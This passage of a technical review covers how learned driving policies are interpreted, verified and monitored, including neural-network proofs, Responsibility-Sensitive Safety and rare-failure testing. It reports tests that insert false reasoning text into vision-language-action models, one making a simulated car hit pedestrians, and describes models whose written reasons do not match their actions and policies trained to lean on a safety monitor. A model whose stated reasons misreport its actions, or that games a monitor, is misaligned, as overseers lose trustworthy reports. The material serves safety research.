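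Inverse reinforcement learning tries to recover the missing objective from recorded driving, but many rewards fit the same recordings. A reward of zero everywhere fits any driving at all, since no action is better than another. Less trivially, take any reward r and any bounded function Φ of the situation, and define

$$r'_t = r_t + \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

When these are added up over a drive with no fixed end, the Φ terms cancel except for the first:

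$$\sum_t \gamma^t r'_t = \sum_t \gamma^t r_t - \Phi(s_0)$$

Every policy's total reward changes by the same amount, so the best policy stays the same. If Φ is high near petrol stations, r′ produces the same driving as r, even though it seems to describe a driver who likes petrol stations.

That ambiguity is harmless, because the two rewards lead to the same driving in every situation. A more serious one arises when rewards lead to the same driving only in the recorded situations. Suppose every driver in the data keeps to 50 km/h on city streets. They may be obeying the limit, matching the traffic or saving fuel. A clone that learned any of these rules would predict the recordings equally well, but on an empty road with a limit of 80 km/h the rules lead to different speeds. More recordings can separate the rules only if the limit, the speed of traffic and the most economical speed differ in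 them.

Some imitation methods do produce an explicit objective. The survey *End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes planners that learn a cost for each possible path. They are trained to give the human's path the lowest cost, and they then drive the lowest-cost path. The survey credits these methods with making decisions easier to interpret. An engineer can see that the cost is high around a parked van, much as the Gigaflow team could see a low value in front of a moving car. But many cost maps would rank the human's path first, so an engineer can use the map to see how this planner chooses but can't infer from it what the human drivers cared about.

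### Driving models that write out their reasons

A newer approach is to have the model generate an explanation of its driving. Vision-language-action models take camera images and output a short text about the situation and a planned path. A typical text might state that the car should move right within its lane because a stopped truck blocks the left side. NVIDIA's Alpamayo models are the most closely studied. NVIDIA presents the latest, Alpamayo 2 Super, as making decisions "in a way developers can inspect, validate and trust".

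The texts come from imitation learning, and what they can reveal depends on how NVIDIA makes the training examples. According to *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), the paper that introduced Alpamayo 1, a human annotator first looks at the two seconds before a driving decision and lists the things that could have caused it. The annotator then watches the next six seconds, picks the decision from a fixed list of seven for speed and eight for position, and writes a sentence linking it to the listed causes. Only about a tenth of the examples are human-verified, and a large model such as GPT-5 annotates most of the rest in the same way. Listing the causes first keeps later events out of the explanation. But nobody asks the driver, so each text is an outsider's inference about why the driver acted, and it is as ambiguous as any other inferred aim.

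The architecture also means that the path can be generated without relying on the text. In the design described in *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026), a second network, the action expert, generates the path while reading the first network's stored record of everything it has processed. That record includes the images and the car's recent motion as well as the written reason, so the action expert could plan from the images and ignore the text. In some other models, according to the survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), the text and the path come from shared visual features, and the path does not explicitly depend on the text.

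### Does the text control the path?

To find out, researchers replace the text and check whether the path changes. In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) did this at Uber with Alpamayo 1, Alpamayo 1.5 and ORION, a model with a different design. They ran the models on empty roads in CARLA and inserted text about obstacles that were not there. As a control, they reinserted each model's own text the same way, which changed nothing in any of 24 experiments.

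Alpamayo 1.5 responded to the meaning of the inserted text. Text about a stopped car shortened the planned distance over two seconds by 39 centimetres on average, and text telling it to accelerate lengthened the distance by 8 centimetres. In closed loop, after 5.9 seconds with the stopped-car text, the car was 20 metres behind where it would otherwise have been. On a suburban road where the model kept writing about speed bumps and animals that did not exist, the car got stuck in all four trials. With the acceleration text inserted, it finished the route every time.

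ORION's texts also changed its path, but their meaning made no difference. A text that ORION had written before braking shortened the distance it planned to cover in three seconds by 44 centimetres. The same words in random order shortened it by 43, and the single word "depicts", repeated, shortened it by 85. Yet ORION's texts matched its movements better than the other two models' texts matched theirs. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that both the text and the path followed from the same images, so agreement between them does not show that one caused the other.

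Because the written reason strongly influences the car's actions in Alpamayo 1.5, a mistake in the text can cause a crash. The researchers put an obstacle on the simulated road and inserted a false statement that the road was clear. The car then hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and one in the middle of the road in three of four. Without the inserted text, it always stopped. The false text had no effect when a stopped car filled the lane.

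CARLA's artificial images were unfamiliar to the Alpamayo models, which probably made them rely on the text more than usual. Nguyen and colleagues therefore treat the effect sizes as upper limits. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) reports similar tests on recordings of real roads. The team edited each model's own text and measured how far the planned path moved, on average, beyond the shift caused by merely rewording it. For comparison, they also measured how far the path moved when they blanked the cameras. The table gives the results in metres for 349 driving events.

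| Change | Alpamayo 1 | Alpamayo 1.5 | AutoVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the decision as a different one | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.26 |
| Negate the decision with a fixed template | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.04 |
| Insert the decision from another scene | 0.07 | 0.48 | 0.11 |
| Delete the text | 0.22 | under 0.01 | 0.67 |
| Replace the text with meaningless filler | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.44 |
| Blank the cameras | 3.24 | 3.28 | 2.58 |

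Alpamayo 1.5 again responded to meaning, while AutoVLA, a model that writes longer chains of reasoning, responded mainly to whether there was a normal text at all. Manalu and colleagues call the link weak because even the largest effect in Alpamayo 1.5 is about a fifth of the effect of blanking the cameras. That comparison is harsh, since a car that cannot see should drive very differently. The edit with the largest effect moved the end of the planned path about 2.1 metres more than rewording did, which is more than half the width of a typical lane. The two studies are compatible if the text is one input among several and matters more when the images are unfamiliar or show an empty road.

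Manalu and colleagues also checked whether the unedited text described the path. When Alpamayo 1.5 wrote that it would move left or right, the path ended on that side in 71 of 155 scenes, no better than chance. The path matched the text in 59 of 121 scenes for Alpamayo 1 and 66 of 74 for AutoVLA. The test is probably unfair to the Alpamayo models, which often write about small shifts within a lane. A car that follows its lane for 80 metres around a bend with a 500-metre radius ends up about 6.4 metres to one side of its original heading, so a half-metre shift the other way doesn't change which side it ends on.

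Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, examined 150 pairs of text and path that Alpamayo 1.5 produced in simulated reconstructions of real drives. They judged by hand whether the path matched the text, taking the road into account. A third of the texts were unreliable, mostly because they cited something the images did not support, such as a lead vehicle that was actually in the next lane. Texts about lane keeping were reliable in 61 of 75 cases, and texts about lane changes in 16 of 42. Of the 100 reliable texts, 26 did not match the path.

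Paths that did not match the text were also unsafe more often (7 of 26) than paths that did (2 of 74). Checking the text against the path can therefore be useful even if the text does not cause the path. The sample is small, and the researchers chose it to cover many kinds of scene, so the rates do not describe ordinary driving.

Manalu and colleagues erased from the camera images the object that a model had named as its reason, along with its shadows and reflections, and ran the model again. This is like deleting an entry from Gigaflow's list, but it takes far more work. For 157 objects named by Alpamayo 1.5, they needed 1,332 masks to mark the object in individual frames, and people had to check or correct many of them. The model's new texts consistently left out the erased object, but its new paths did not always carry out the manoeuvre that the new text described.

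Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDriveBench*, tested whether models that can answer questions about cause and effect also plan accordingly. They sorted the visible objects in real scenes into those that affect the car now, such as a green light; those that could affect it within half a second, such as a pedestrian waiting at the kerb; and those that have no bearing on it, such as a van parked on the shoulder. Of 13 models, the best answered 70.6% of the questions correctly and four did worse than random guessing. Models that answered more accurately did not plan better paths when the question changed the scene. The answer key is partly a matter of judgment, since an AI model drew up the causal graphs and human reviewers had to correct 46% of them.

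### What reinforcement learning does to the link

The *Alpamayo-R1* paper adds reinforcement learning after imitation, for one reason because the policy's text and path can be inconsistent. For one part of the reward, a large model scores the text from 0 to 5 against the annotated text. Another part checks whether the text matches the path. A program converts the path into simple movements such as "gentle decelerate" and "steer left", and the reward is 1 if they match the written decision and 0 otherwise. The rest of the reward scores the path for collisions, comfort and closeness to the human's path.

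A policy can earn the matching reward either by driving as its text describes or by writing text that fits the path it would have driven anyway. The text helps cause the driving only in the first case.

Two comparisons suggest that the training strengthened the link. In the Uber tests, inserted texts affected Alpamayo 1.5 three to five times as much as Alpamayo 1. Manalu and colleagues found that Alpamayo 1.5 responded to all three kinds of changed decision, while Alpamayo 1 responded strongly to only one. Both teams note that the released Alpamayo 1 lacks the reinforcement learning stage. Manalu and colleagues treat this as the only difference between the models, but according to Nguyen and colleagues, Alpamayo 1.5 also has a stronger underlying language model and more training data. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 1.5 10B* (2026) confirms that the language model is newer. Neither comparison can therefore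 isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* They first compared Alpamayo versions with and without the reinforcement learning stage on 200 scenes and found that this stage often improved the path even when the text stayed the same or got worse. They then trained their own planner by imitation and refined copies of it with different rewards. The planners were trained on American roads, and the table shows their results on about 20,000 scenes in Germany. A text counts as consistent if it fits the scene, its own steps and the path.

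| Training after imitation | Average path error (m) | Consistent texts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.12 | 27.7% |
| Reward for a path close to the human's | 4.17 | 43.4% |
| Reward for text that helps predict the path | 5.55 | 25.0% |
| Reward from a model that compares the text with the expert's | 4.28 | 57.5% |
| Reward for a path close to the human's and for consistency | 4.32 | 61.4% |

Reinforcement learning on the path alone raised consistency by about 16 points. Adding a reward for consistency raised it by about 34 points but also increased path error by 4%. The effect depends on the reward, since one that seemed designed to tie the text to the path made consistency slightly worse. The gain may also be partly overstated, because Google's Gemini both scored consistency in the test and labelled the examples used to train the consistency reward.

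Foutter and colleagues hoped that planners whose text matched their path would cope better with rare hazards. To test this, they painted fires, falling cyclists and wrong-way vehicles into 66 German scenes. Their planner's text and path were both appropriate in 7.6% of the scenes, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo 1.5. They describe this as a 1.6-fold improvement, but the difference is between about five scenes and three. They also acknowledge that even perfect consistency would not prove that the model used the text, because it could still compute the path without it.

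### The dispute over end-to-end models

Waymo argues that a network that turns camera pixels directly into steering commands risks "black box failures", because people find it hard to understand how such a system reaches its decisions. Waymo uses a separate run-time monitor for this reason. The company has a commercial interest in this argument and gives no measurement of how well its engineers can explain the decisions of its own system, which also depends on a few large learned models. In the same post, Waymo recommends letting data, rather than human assumptions, determine what is relevant.

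Chen and colleagues reply that an end-to-end model does not have to be a single black box. It can have separate parts for detecting objects, predicting movement and planning, with outputs that people can inspect, and engineers can still train the parts together for better driving. They accept that the older modular design is easier to interpret and debug, but say that errors can accumulate from one module to the next.

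KE:SAI's open policy takes the middle course. An engineer can check the map that its perception network produces to see whether the network detected a pedestrian. However, KE:SAI explains that the planner receives 64 summary vectors from the perception network, not the map. A pedestrian on the map shows that the information was available, but not that the planner used it. In a modular system, where the planner receives a list of detected objects, an engineer can delete the pedestrian from the list and run the planner again. If that planner is also a neural network, though, its objective is no easier to see.

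The strongest argument for behavioural tests is that other road users are affected only by what the car does. If a policy brakes when a pedestrian is present and drives on when the pedestrian is absent, across thousands of varied scenes, it matters little whether anyone can describe its internal calculations. Testers can change the inputs and watch the output without access to the network's interior, and this works equally well for clones and reward-trained policies. The weakness is that a test only shows how the policy behaves in the scenes someone thought to build. A true explanation would also apply to other scenes, but the written reasons studied so far are not accurate enough to provide that.

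These tests also require access to the network. The researchers could edit Alpamayo's texts because NVIDIA released the model's weights, although KE:SAI notes that the training data and recipe for Alpamayo 1 remain private. People outside Waymo cannot delete a pedestrian from its planner's inputs and see whether the car still brakes.

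## Mathematical proof and run-time safety checks

Deleting a pedestrian from a network's inputs shows how the policy drives in one scene. A proof can cover infinitely many scenes at once, provided that someone can describe them exactly. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives the general form of the problem. For a network Φ, a set of inputs X and a set of unsafe outputs S, a program called a verifier tries to show that

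$$\Phi(x) \notin S \quad \text{for every } x \in X$$

The verifier may find a proof, find an input that breaks the claim (a counterexample), or stop without an answer. It works from the trained weights, so the same method applies to cloned and reward-trained policies.

### Passing intervals through a braking controller

Suppose a tiny network brakes for a stationary obstacle. Its inputs are the gap d in metres and the speed v in metres per second, and its output b is the braking in m/s². It has two neurons of the common ReLU type, which replace negative values with zero:

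$$h_1 = \max(0,\; v - 0.2d) \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\; 0.1d) \qquad b = h_1 + h_2$$

The claim to prove is that the network brakes at 5.5 m/s² or more whenever the gap is between 10 and 20 metres and the speed is between 8 and 10 m/s. A car that brakes at a constant 5.5 m/s² from 10 m/s stops within 9.1 metres, which is just under the smallest gap of 10 metres.

The smallest possible h₁ is 8 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 and the largest is 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 8. The value of h₂ lies between 1 and 2. Adding the intervals puts b between 5 and 10. The proof fails because 5 is less than 5.5. The network never brakes as weakly as 5, but the calculation produced that bound by combining a gap of 20 metres in one neuron with a gap of 10 metres in the other.

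Splitting the set fixes this. For gaps of 10 to 15 metres, h₁ is at least 5 and h₂ at least 1, so b is at least 6. For gaps of 15 to 20 metres, h₁ is at least 4 and h₂ at least 1.5, so b is at least 5.5, which completes the proof. Better tools also track how each value depends on the input. CROWN, a widely used method, bounds each neuron's output between two straight lines, which lets the terms in d partly cancel. Here it would find the true minimum of 6 without splitting.

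The proof covers a single decision. Once the car slows below 8 metres per second, it leaves the set the proof covers, and this network brakes less at lower speeds. A car that starts 10 metres from the obstacle at 10 metres per second hits it after 2.7 seconds, still moving at 0.8 metres per second. A closed-loop proof would have to use the car's equations of motion to work out every gap and speed that the network's possible outputs could produce a tenth of a second later, and repeat this until the car stops. Any looseness in the bounds at one step carries over into the next.

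### How large a network the tools can handle

If a verifier cannot determine whether a ReLU neuron outputs zero, it may have to check both cases. Fifty such neurons allow about 10¹⁵ combinations. Verifying ReLU networks is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every network. For large networks, the tools usually compute bounds that are always valid but sometimes too loose to show whether the property being checked holds.

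Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, compared 13 tools on the same problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 cases in the main track. The table shows some of its results.

| Network | Parameters | Cases settled | Claim proved | Counterexample found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision advice for aircraft (5 inputs) | 13,000 | 186 of 186 | 139 | 47 |
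| Small photographs | 2.5–3.8 million | 160 of 200 | 127 | 33 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 36 of 45 | 0 | 36 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 of 200 | 123 | 0 |
| Large photographs (VGG-16) | 138 million | 18 of 18 | 18 | 0 |

A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The 138-million-parameter network was easy partly because the questions were narrow. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes them as small changes to one photograph, affecting anything from a single pixel to the whole image. Transformers contain more complicated operations, and the transformer benchmark's designers deliberately kept their networks shallow and narrow. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer cases. But the designers had removed most cases with known counterexamples,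 so the benchmark would rarely reveal when a tool wrongly declares a network safe. ACT gave ten wrong or unsupported answers on other problems, and even the winner gave one. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

Most driving models are beyond this range. KE:SAI's policy has 68 million parameters, and Alpamayo 1, which is built around a transformer language model, has 10 billion. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) attempted partial proofs about GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, covering attention in the first two layers and very small changes to the input. In the second layer, its new method certified 47.9% of cases at the smallest change reported, compared with 0.2% for CROWN. The policy that Chang and colleagues trained with SPACeR has about 65,000 parameters and receives positions instead of images, so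 its size alone would not rule out a proof.

The competition also had an adaptive cruise control problem, and the winner settled all 50 cases, proving 34 claims and refuting 16. Two other tools refuted 17, so the tools disagreed on at least one case. The rules allow this when a supposed counterexample comes within 0.0001 of breaking the limit, because tools round numbers differently.

### Proofs about fog and darkness

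A proof's usefulness often depends on the set of inputs it covers. Most verification of image networks allows every pixel to change independently by a small amount. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) point out in *Testing Between the Test Cases* that such a set, if it is large enough to contain a night-time image, also contains images that no camera could produce.

They used a narrower set for four small steering networks in CARLA, with 5,152 to 101,888 ReLU neurons. Large networks trained by behaviour cloning and DAgger served as teachers, and the small ones learned from them. At each point on a road, the researchers rendered a clear image and a second image from the same position in fog, at night or in low sun. The verifier then considered every blend of the two:

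$$x(s) = x_{\text{clear}} + s\,(x_{\text{condition}} - x_{\text{clear}}), \qquad 0 \le s \le 1$$

It handles one unknown number at each point instead of thousands of pixels. The researchers split the range of s into 16 pieces, for the same reason that splitting the gap helped the braking controller. With four pieces, one bound was 7% above the limit.

The limit was about 0.84 degrees. A car in the centre of the lane had 0.67 metres to spare on either side, and at 20 miles per hour a steering error of that size would use up this room in 1.85 seconds. A network passed if the average change in its steering along the road stayed below the limit for every choice of strengths.

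The verifier's verdicts matched the closed-loop driving results in 10 of 12 informative cases. In the other two, it did not certify a network that stayed in its lane. All six highway cases matched, but the researchers had chosen the 1.85-second figure from driving on that road. They reused the figure on the second road, where four of six cases matched.

Two of those matches are less convincing than they look. A network trained only on clear images left its lane on every lap in fog and in low sun, although its bias at full strength was only 0.69 of the limit in fog and 0.37 in low sun. The network failed verification because its bias exceeded the limit at intermediate strengths. Ghalan and colleagues attribute the failed laps to this excess, but those laps used full strength, where the bias was within the limit. The bounds may have missed the failures because they apply to views from fixed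 positions on the route, while a car that has begun to drift sees the road from elsewhere. If so, the proof would miss compounding error.

### "Do not hit a pedestrian"

To prove that a camera-based policy never hits a pedestrian, the verifier needs a definition of the set of all images in which a pedestrian is in the car's path. Nobody can write that definition in terms of pixel values, because the set would have to include images such as a child half hidden by a van or a person carrying a mattress. A program that decided whether an image belonged to the set would itself be a pedestrian detector, with errors of its own. A larger network or a faster verifier would not supply the definition.

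Researchers can use an image-generating network in place of the missing definition. In one competition benchmark, a generator takes a distance and four numbers describing the surroundings, and produces a picture of a vehicle at that distance. A second network estimates the distance from the picture, and the verifier checks that the estimate is close to the true value. The winner settled 20 of 21 such cases. These proofs cover only the pictures the generator can produce, which are at most 64 by 64 pixels and omit much of what appears on real streets.

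A privileged planner avoids this difficulty because it receives a pedestrian as a position, so "do not hit" means keeping a distance above zero. But a closed-loop proof also needs a description of what other people may do next. If they may do anything physically possible, no policy can be proved safe. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) gives the example of a car surrounded by others on a motorway, where no action by the car can guarantee that none of them will hit it. If the proof instead assumes that everyone follows the Intelligent Driver Model, it does not cover people who behave differently. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, concludes that public evidence for end-to-end driving still consists mainly of benchmark scores, with few safety certificates that a company could deploy.

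### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Engineers can prove that a set of actions, often called a safety envelope, is safe and then restrict the policy to that set. The proof does not involve the policy's weights, so the policy can be of any size.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, proposed one such envelope, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). It turns five common-sense rules into formulas, including not hitting anyone from behind and not cutting in recklessly. RSS is meant to ensure that the car never causes a crash, though the car could still be in one that others cause.

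For following another vehicle, the formula assumes a bad sequence of events. The car in front brakes as hard as $a_{\text{max,brake}}$. The car behind accelerates at up to $a_{\text{max,accel}}$ during its response time ρ, then brakes at no less than $a_{\text{min,brake}}$. With speeds $v_r$ for the rear car and $v_f$ for the front one, the safe distance is

$$d_{\min} = \left[\, v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a_{\text{max,accel}}\,\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + \rho\, a_{\text{max,accel}})^2}{2a_{\text{min,brake}}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2a_{\text{max,brake}}} \right]_+$$

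where the brackets replace a negative result with zero. The paper leaves the values to regulators. Suppose that both cars drive at 15 metres per second, ρ is 0.5 seconds, the rear car accelerates at up to 3 m/s² and then brakes at 4, and the front car brakes at up to 8. The distance is then 7.5 + 0.4 + 34.0 − 14.1 = 27.8 metres, which the rear car covers in about 1.9 seconds.

If the gap falls below this distance, the rear car has to respond as assumed in the formula, braking until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The proof works by induction. No collision can happen while the gap is safe. When the gap first becomes unsafe, it is still long enough for the response, which ends with either a safe gap or the rear car stopped, and the argument then repeats. The guarantee therefore doesn't weaken as the drive gets longer, unlike the worst-case bounds for cloned policies.

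*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) states parts of RSS in formal logic and proves them separately for cars driving in the same direction and towards each other. Two cars approaching each other in one lane are both responsible for braking. With the values above and both braking at 4 m/s², they need about 84 metres between them.

### Envelopes for a controller, and barrier functions

*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) proves an envelope for adaptive cruise control. Its central condition is that the car always has room for an emergency stop:

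$$2B\,p \ge v^2$$

Here p is the gap, v is the closing speed and B is the emergency braking. If engineers put the tiny braking network inside this envelope, with B = 5.5 and ten checks a second, the network drives until the gap is less than 20 centimetres, when emergency braking takes over and prevents the collision. Because the controller in this model chooses its acceleration relative to the car ahead, the model leaves out sudden braking by that car, which RSS includes.

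A control barrier function makes the limit tighten gradually. It is a function h of the situation that is positive when the car is safe and zero at the boundary. The controller must keep

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha h$$

so h may shrink quickly when it is large but cannot fall below zero. For the stationary obstacle, one choice is the gap minus the stopping distance, h = d − v²/(2B). The condition then requires braking of at least B(1 − αh/v). With B = 5.5, α = 0.5 per second and a speed of 10 metres per second, this is 2.5 m/s² at 20 metres and 4.7 m/s² at 12 metres, and it reaches the full 5.5 at 9.1 metres. A filter passes on the policy's braking if it meets the requirement and otherwise raises it just enough.

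Finding h for a busy junction is difficult. One option is to train a network as the certificate and verify it afterwards. The 2026 competition included 12 such networks for simple control tasks with two to six variables. The winner proved six correct and found counterexamples for the other six, so a learned certificate is of little use until someone has checked it. A reinforcement learning policy's value network is less suited as a starting point than it may seem, because it averages over likely outcomes and a certificate has to hold in every situation.

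Han, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Crisp-Drive*, add that barrier functions and run-time filters reduce immediate violations but don't model how interactions between several road users develop over longer periods. For example, a car can satisfy every safety condition at a junction and still wait there indefinitely.

### Monitors that veto a plan

Many systems enforce the limits with a separate run-time monitor. The monitor in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) predicts where each command from the planner would lead. If every predicted situation is acceptable, the car carries out the command. Otherwise, the monitor rejects it and switches to a fallback that slows the car and keeps it in its lane.

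Monitors differ in what they check. *ROSE-Drive* (2026) describes a filter that checks each command against traffic rules and against lidar measurements along the planned path, and can brake instead of following the command. *Causal Scene Narration* (2026) uses a monitor that switches to CARLA's rule-based driver if the planned path disagrees with the navigation instruction or the car is stuck. That driver receives the true positions of everything around it, so it could not be used in a real car. Yu and colleagues also mention monitors that compare a plan with the predicted movements of other road users, and detectors for unfamiliar inputs.

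A monitor that vetoes unsafe plans is only as safe as its fallback. RSS reserves room for braking before it is needed, so its proof covers the braking itself. Other monitors brake when every plan fails their checks. *AutoAgent0* (2026) acknowledges that its emergency braking does not carry the same assurance as a plan that has passed its checks. Braking on a level crossing, or just in front of a lorry, could increase the danger.

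### Waymo's validation layer

In August 2026, Waymo gave its fullest account of its monitor, which it calls an independent validation layer. The layer blocks any proposed trajectory that breaks "hard physics-based constraints" or traffic laws, or that risks a collision. But Waymo also describes the layer as "AI-based" and says its techniques include reinforcement learning and reasoning inspired by generative AI.

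How learned parts affect the guarantee depends on what they do. If they only suggest alternative paths and a fixed formula makes the final decision, the formula's proof still holds. If they estimate where a cyclist is or which law applies, the guarantee depends on those estimates being correct. If a network decides whether a path is acceptable, there is no proof of the kind RSS provides, and the evidence has to come from testing, as it does for the policy. Waymo does not specify in its description which of these arrangements it uses.

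A learned check can still prevent many crashes. It may recognise a hazard that no formula covers, such as a police officer directing traffic. Its value depends on whether its errors differ from the policy's. If both rely on the same detector and the detector misses a pedestrian, the policy proposes driving on and the check approves. Separate sensors or separately trained networks make this less likely. The word "independent" in the company's account could mean either of these or only separate software.

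### Objections to run-time checks

Reliance on correct perception is the most serious problem. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reply that engineers can test sensing separately from driving decisions, because recorded data are enough to test it. They propose redundant subsystems to meet their target of one fatal error per billion hours. Two independent subsystems that each failed about once in 32,000 hours would both fail in the same hour about that rarely. They estimate that roughly 100,000 hours of data would be enough for the validation. But the calculation assumes independence, and if just 1% of one subsystem's failures coincided with the other's, perhaps because heavy fog affected both, joint failures would be over 300 times as frequent. Lidar checks like those in *ROSE-Drive* also help, since they need to detect only that something is in the path.

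A cautious formula can also make a car hard to drive behind. If the front car might stop instantly, the safe distance in the RSS example rises from 27.8 to 41.9 metres. If the rear car is instead assumed to brake at 6 m/s² rather than 4, the distance falls from 27.8 to 16.5 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept this trade-off and want regulators to choose reasonable values. A smaller distance lets traffic flow but leaves more cases in which a real driver brakes harder than the formula assumed, and then the proof no longer applies. Even 27.8 metres leaves room for other drivers to cut in on a busy road, and the car then has to brake again.

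Rules may also contradict one another. RSS avoids this in ordinary following because each nearby vehicle only sets an upper limit on the car's acceleration, and obeying the lowest limit satisfies them all. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show that if a car also had to speed up when someone approached fast from behind, the rules could require it to accelerate and brake at once. Traffic law adds other conflicts, such as a solid line that a car must cross to pass a broken-down lorry. Engineers can rank the rules, but then they must also prove that the ranking is safe.

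### Policies that lean on the monitor

The formulas are the same for every policy, but the training method affects how often the monitor intervenes and what happens next. If engineers leave the monitor on during reinforcement learning, it prevents most crashes, so the policy rarely receives the crash penalty. A reward for progress then encourages the policy to drive up to the limit and rely on the monitor to brake, so the car effectively loses one of its two layers of protection. Engineers can counter this by penalizing every intervention or by training with the monitor off.

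A clone trained on human recordings cannot learn this habit, because no monitor was braking for the drivers. But where people follow more closely than the formula allows, a clone that copies them accurately will trigger vetoes. The car then brakes or stands still in places where the recorded drivers kept moving. Codevilla and colleagues' clones sometimes never moved off again after stopping. If a company clones its own fleet's driving, the recordings also contain the monitor's interventions, and the clone may copy the late braking unless engineers remove those moments.

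Engineers can measure how much either kind of policy depends on the run-time monitor by running the same simulated scenes with the monitor on and off. If the crash rate rises from one version of the policy to the next with the monitor off but stays flat with it on, the policy is getting worse and the monitor is preventing the additional crashes.

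## Simulated testing and the search for rare failures

Comparing crash rates with the monitor on and off requires simulated scenes in which crashes happen, but a good policy drives safely through almost all scenes. Testers therefore write difficult scenes themselves or use an algorithm to search for them. Either approach can expose faults without much testing, but using those faults to estimate how often the car would crash in ordinary traffic is much harder. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) treats finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure as separate tasks.

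### Tests from a list of scenarios

In scenario-based testing, the tester picks a situation, such as another car cutting in, and describes it with a few numbers that can vary. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses two numbers for a cut-in, the gap and the difference in speed when the other car starts to move across.

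For the tests in Part II of the study, the same University of Michigan team (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) took 11,701 cut-ins from a public dataset of recorded traffic to see which gaps and speeds occur. For each combination they calculated the gentlest braking that would avoid a collision, then ranked the combinations by how rarely people brake that hard. They discarded trivial cases and those beyond any recorded driver's ability, and sampled 36 of the rest, taking more from the riskier combinations. They ran each case three times and counted a collision in any run as a failure.

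Autoware, an open-source driving system with separate prediction and planning modules, passed tests of six of 14 such skills. It failed on pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, hitting them in 79% of runs, and on unprotected left turns, crashing in 2.6%. It passed on cars cutting in, but overreacted to them in 81% of runs.

Liu and colleagues certify a skill with 95% confidence when the car passes every case. That figure depends on the assumption that a car that passes one case has zero chance of failing a similar one, which suits a simple braking formula better than a complex system. In a separate test by the same team, Autoware got stuck at a roundabout only when another car was in one particular position relative to it, a fault that a grid of test cases could easily miss.

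The team also tested a Tesla Model 3 running FSD 12.5.5 on a track, where low robotic platforms carried a dummy car and a dummy child into its path. The Tesla passed all ten cases. If these cases were random draws from a larger set, a failure rate as high as 26% would still be consistent with that result.

### Why random sampling fails

Random samples of ordinary traffic don't depend on anyone's list of scenarios. If a policy fails in a fraction μ of scenes, N random scenes contain about Nμ failures, and the relative error of the estimate is roughly

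$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{N\mu}}$$

Estimating a failure rate with a relative error of 10% takes about 100 observed failures. If the failure happens once in a million scenes, that means simulating about 100 million scenes. Reducing the error to 1% takes 10 billion scenes, the figure that *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (2022) gives for this case.

Importance sampling reduces the number by making failures more common and then correcting for it. Let p(x) be the probability of scene x in ordinary traffic and q(x) its probability in the search. The estimate is

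$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[\text{failure in } x_i]\;\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}, \qquad x_i \sim q$$

Suppose the search produces a failure once in a hundred scenes, and every failure is 10,000 times as common in the search as on the road. Each one then counts as 1/10,000 of a failure. After 10,000 scenes there are about 100 failures, which add up to about 0.01, and dividing by 10,000 gives an estimated failure rate of one in a million scenes. The error is again about 10%, with a ten-thousandth as many scenes as would be needed if they were sampled as often as they occur on the road.

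The correction works only if q(x) is above zero for every scene in which the car could fail. Suppose the one-in-a-million rate consists of 0.6 crashes with cars cutting in and 0.4 with children running out from behind vans, but the search produces only cut-ins. The estimate will be 0.6 per million, with a calculated error of about 10%, and nothing in the data will show that the true rate is two-thirds higher.

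A search that very rarely produces the children is hardly better. If they appear only as often as on the road, 99.6% of studies with 10,000 scenes will contain no such crash. In the other 0.4%, a single crash counts at full weight and raises the estimate to about 100 per million. The estimates are correct on average, but almost every individual one is too low. *Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025) also warns that estimates become unreliable when the search covers the real distribution poorly.

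*Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (2021) proposes the more cautious approach of estimating an upper bound on the failure rate. A classifier learns which scenes might lead to failure, and the bound covers all of them. A poor classifier makes the bound too high rather than too low.

### Searching with reinforcement learning

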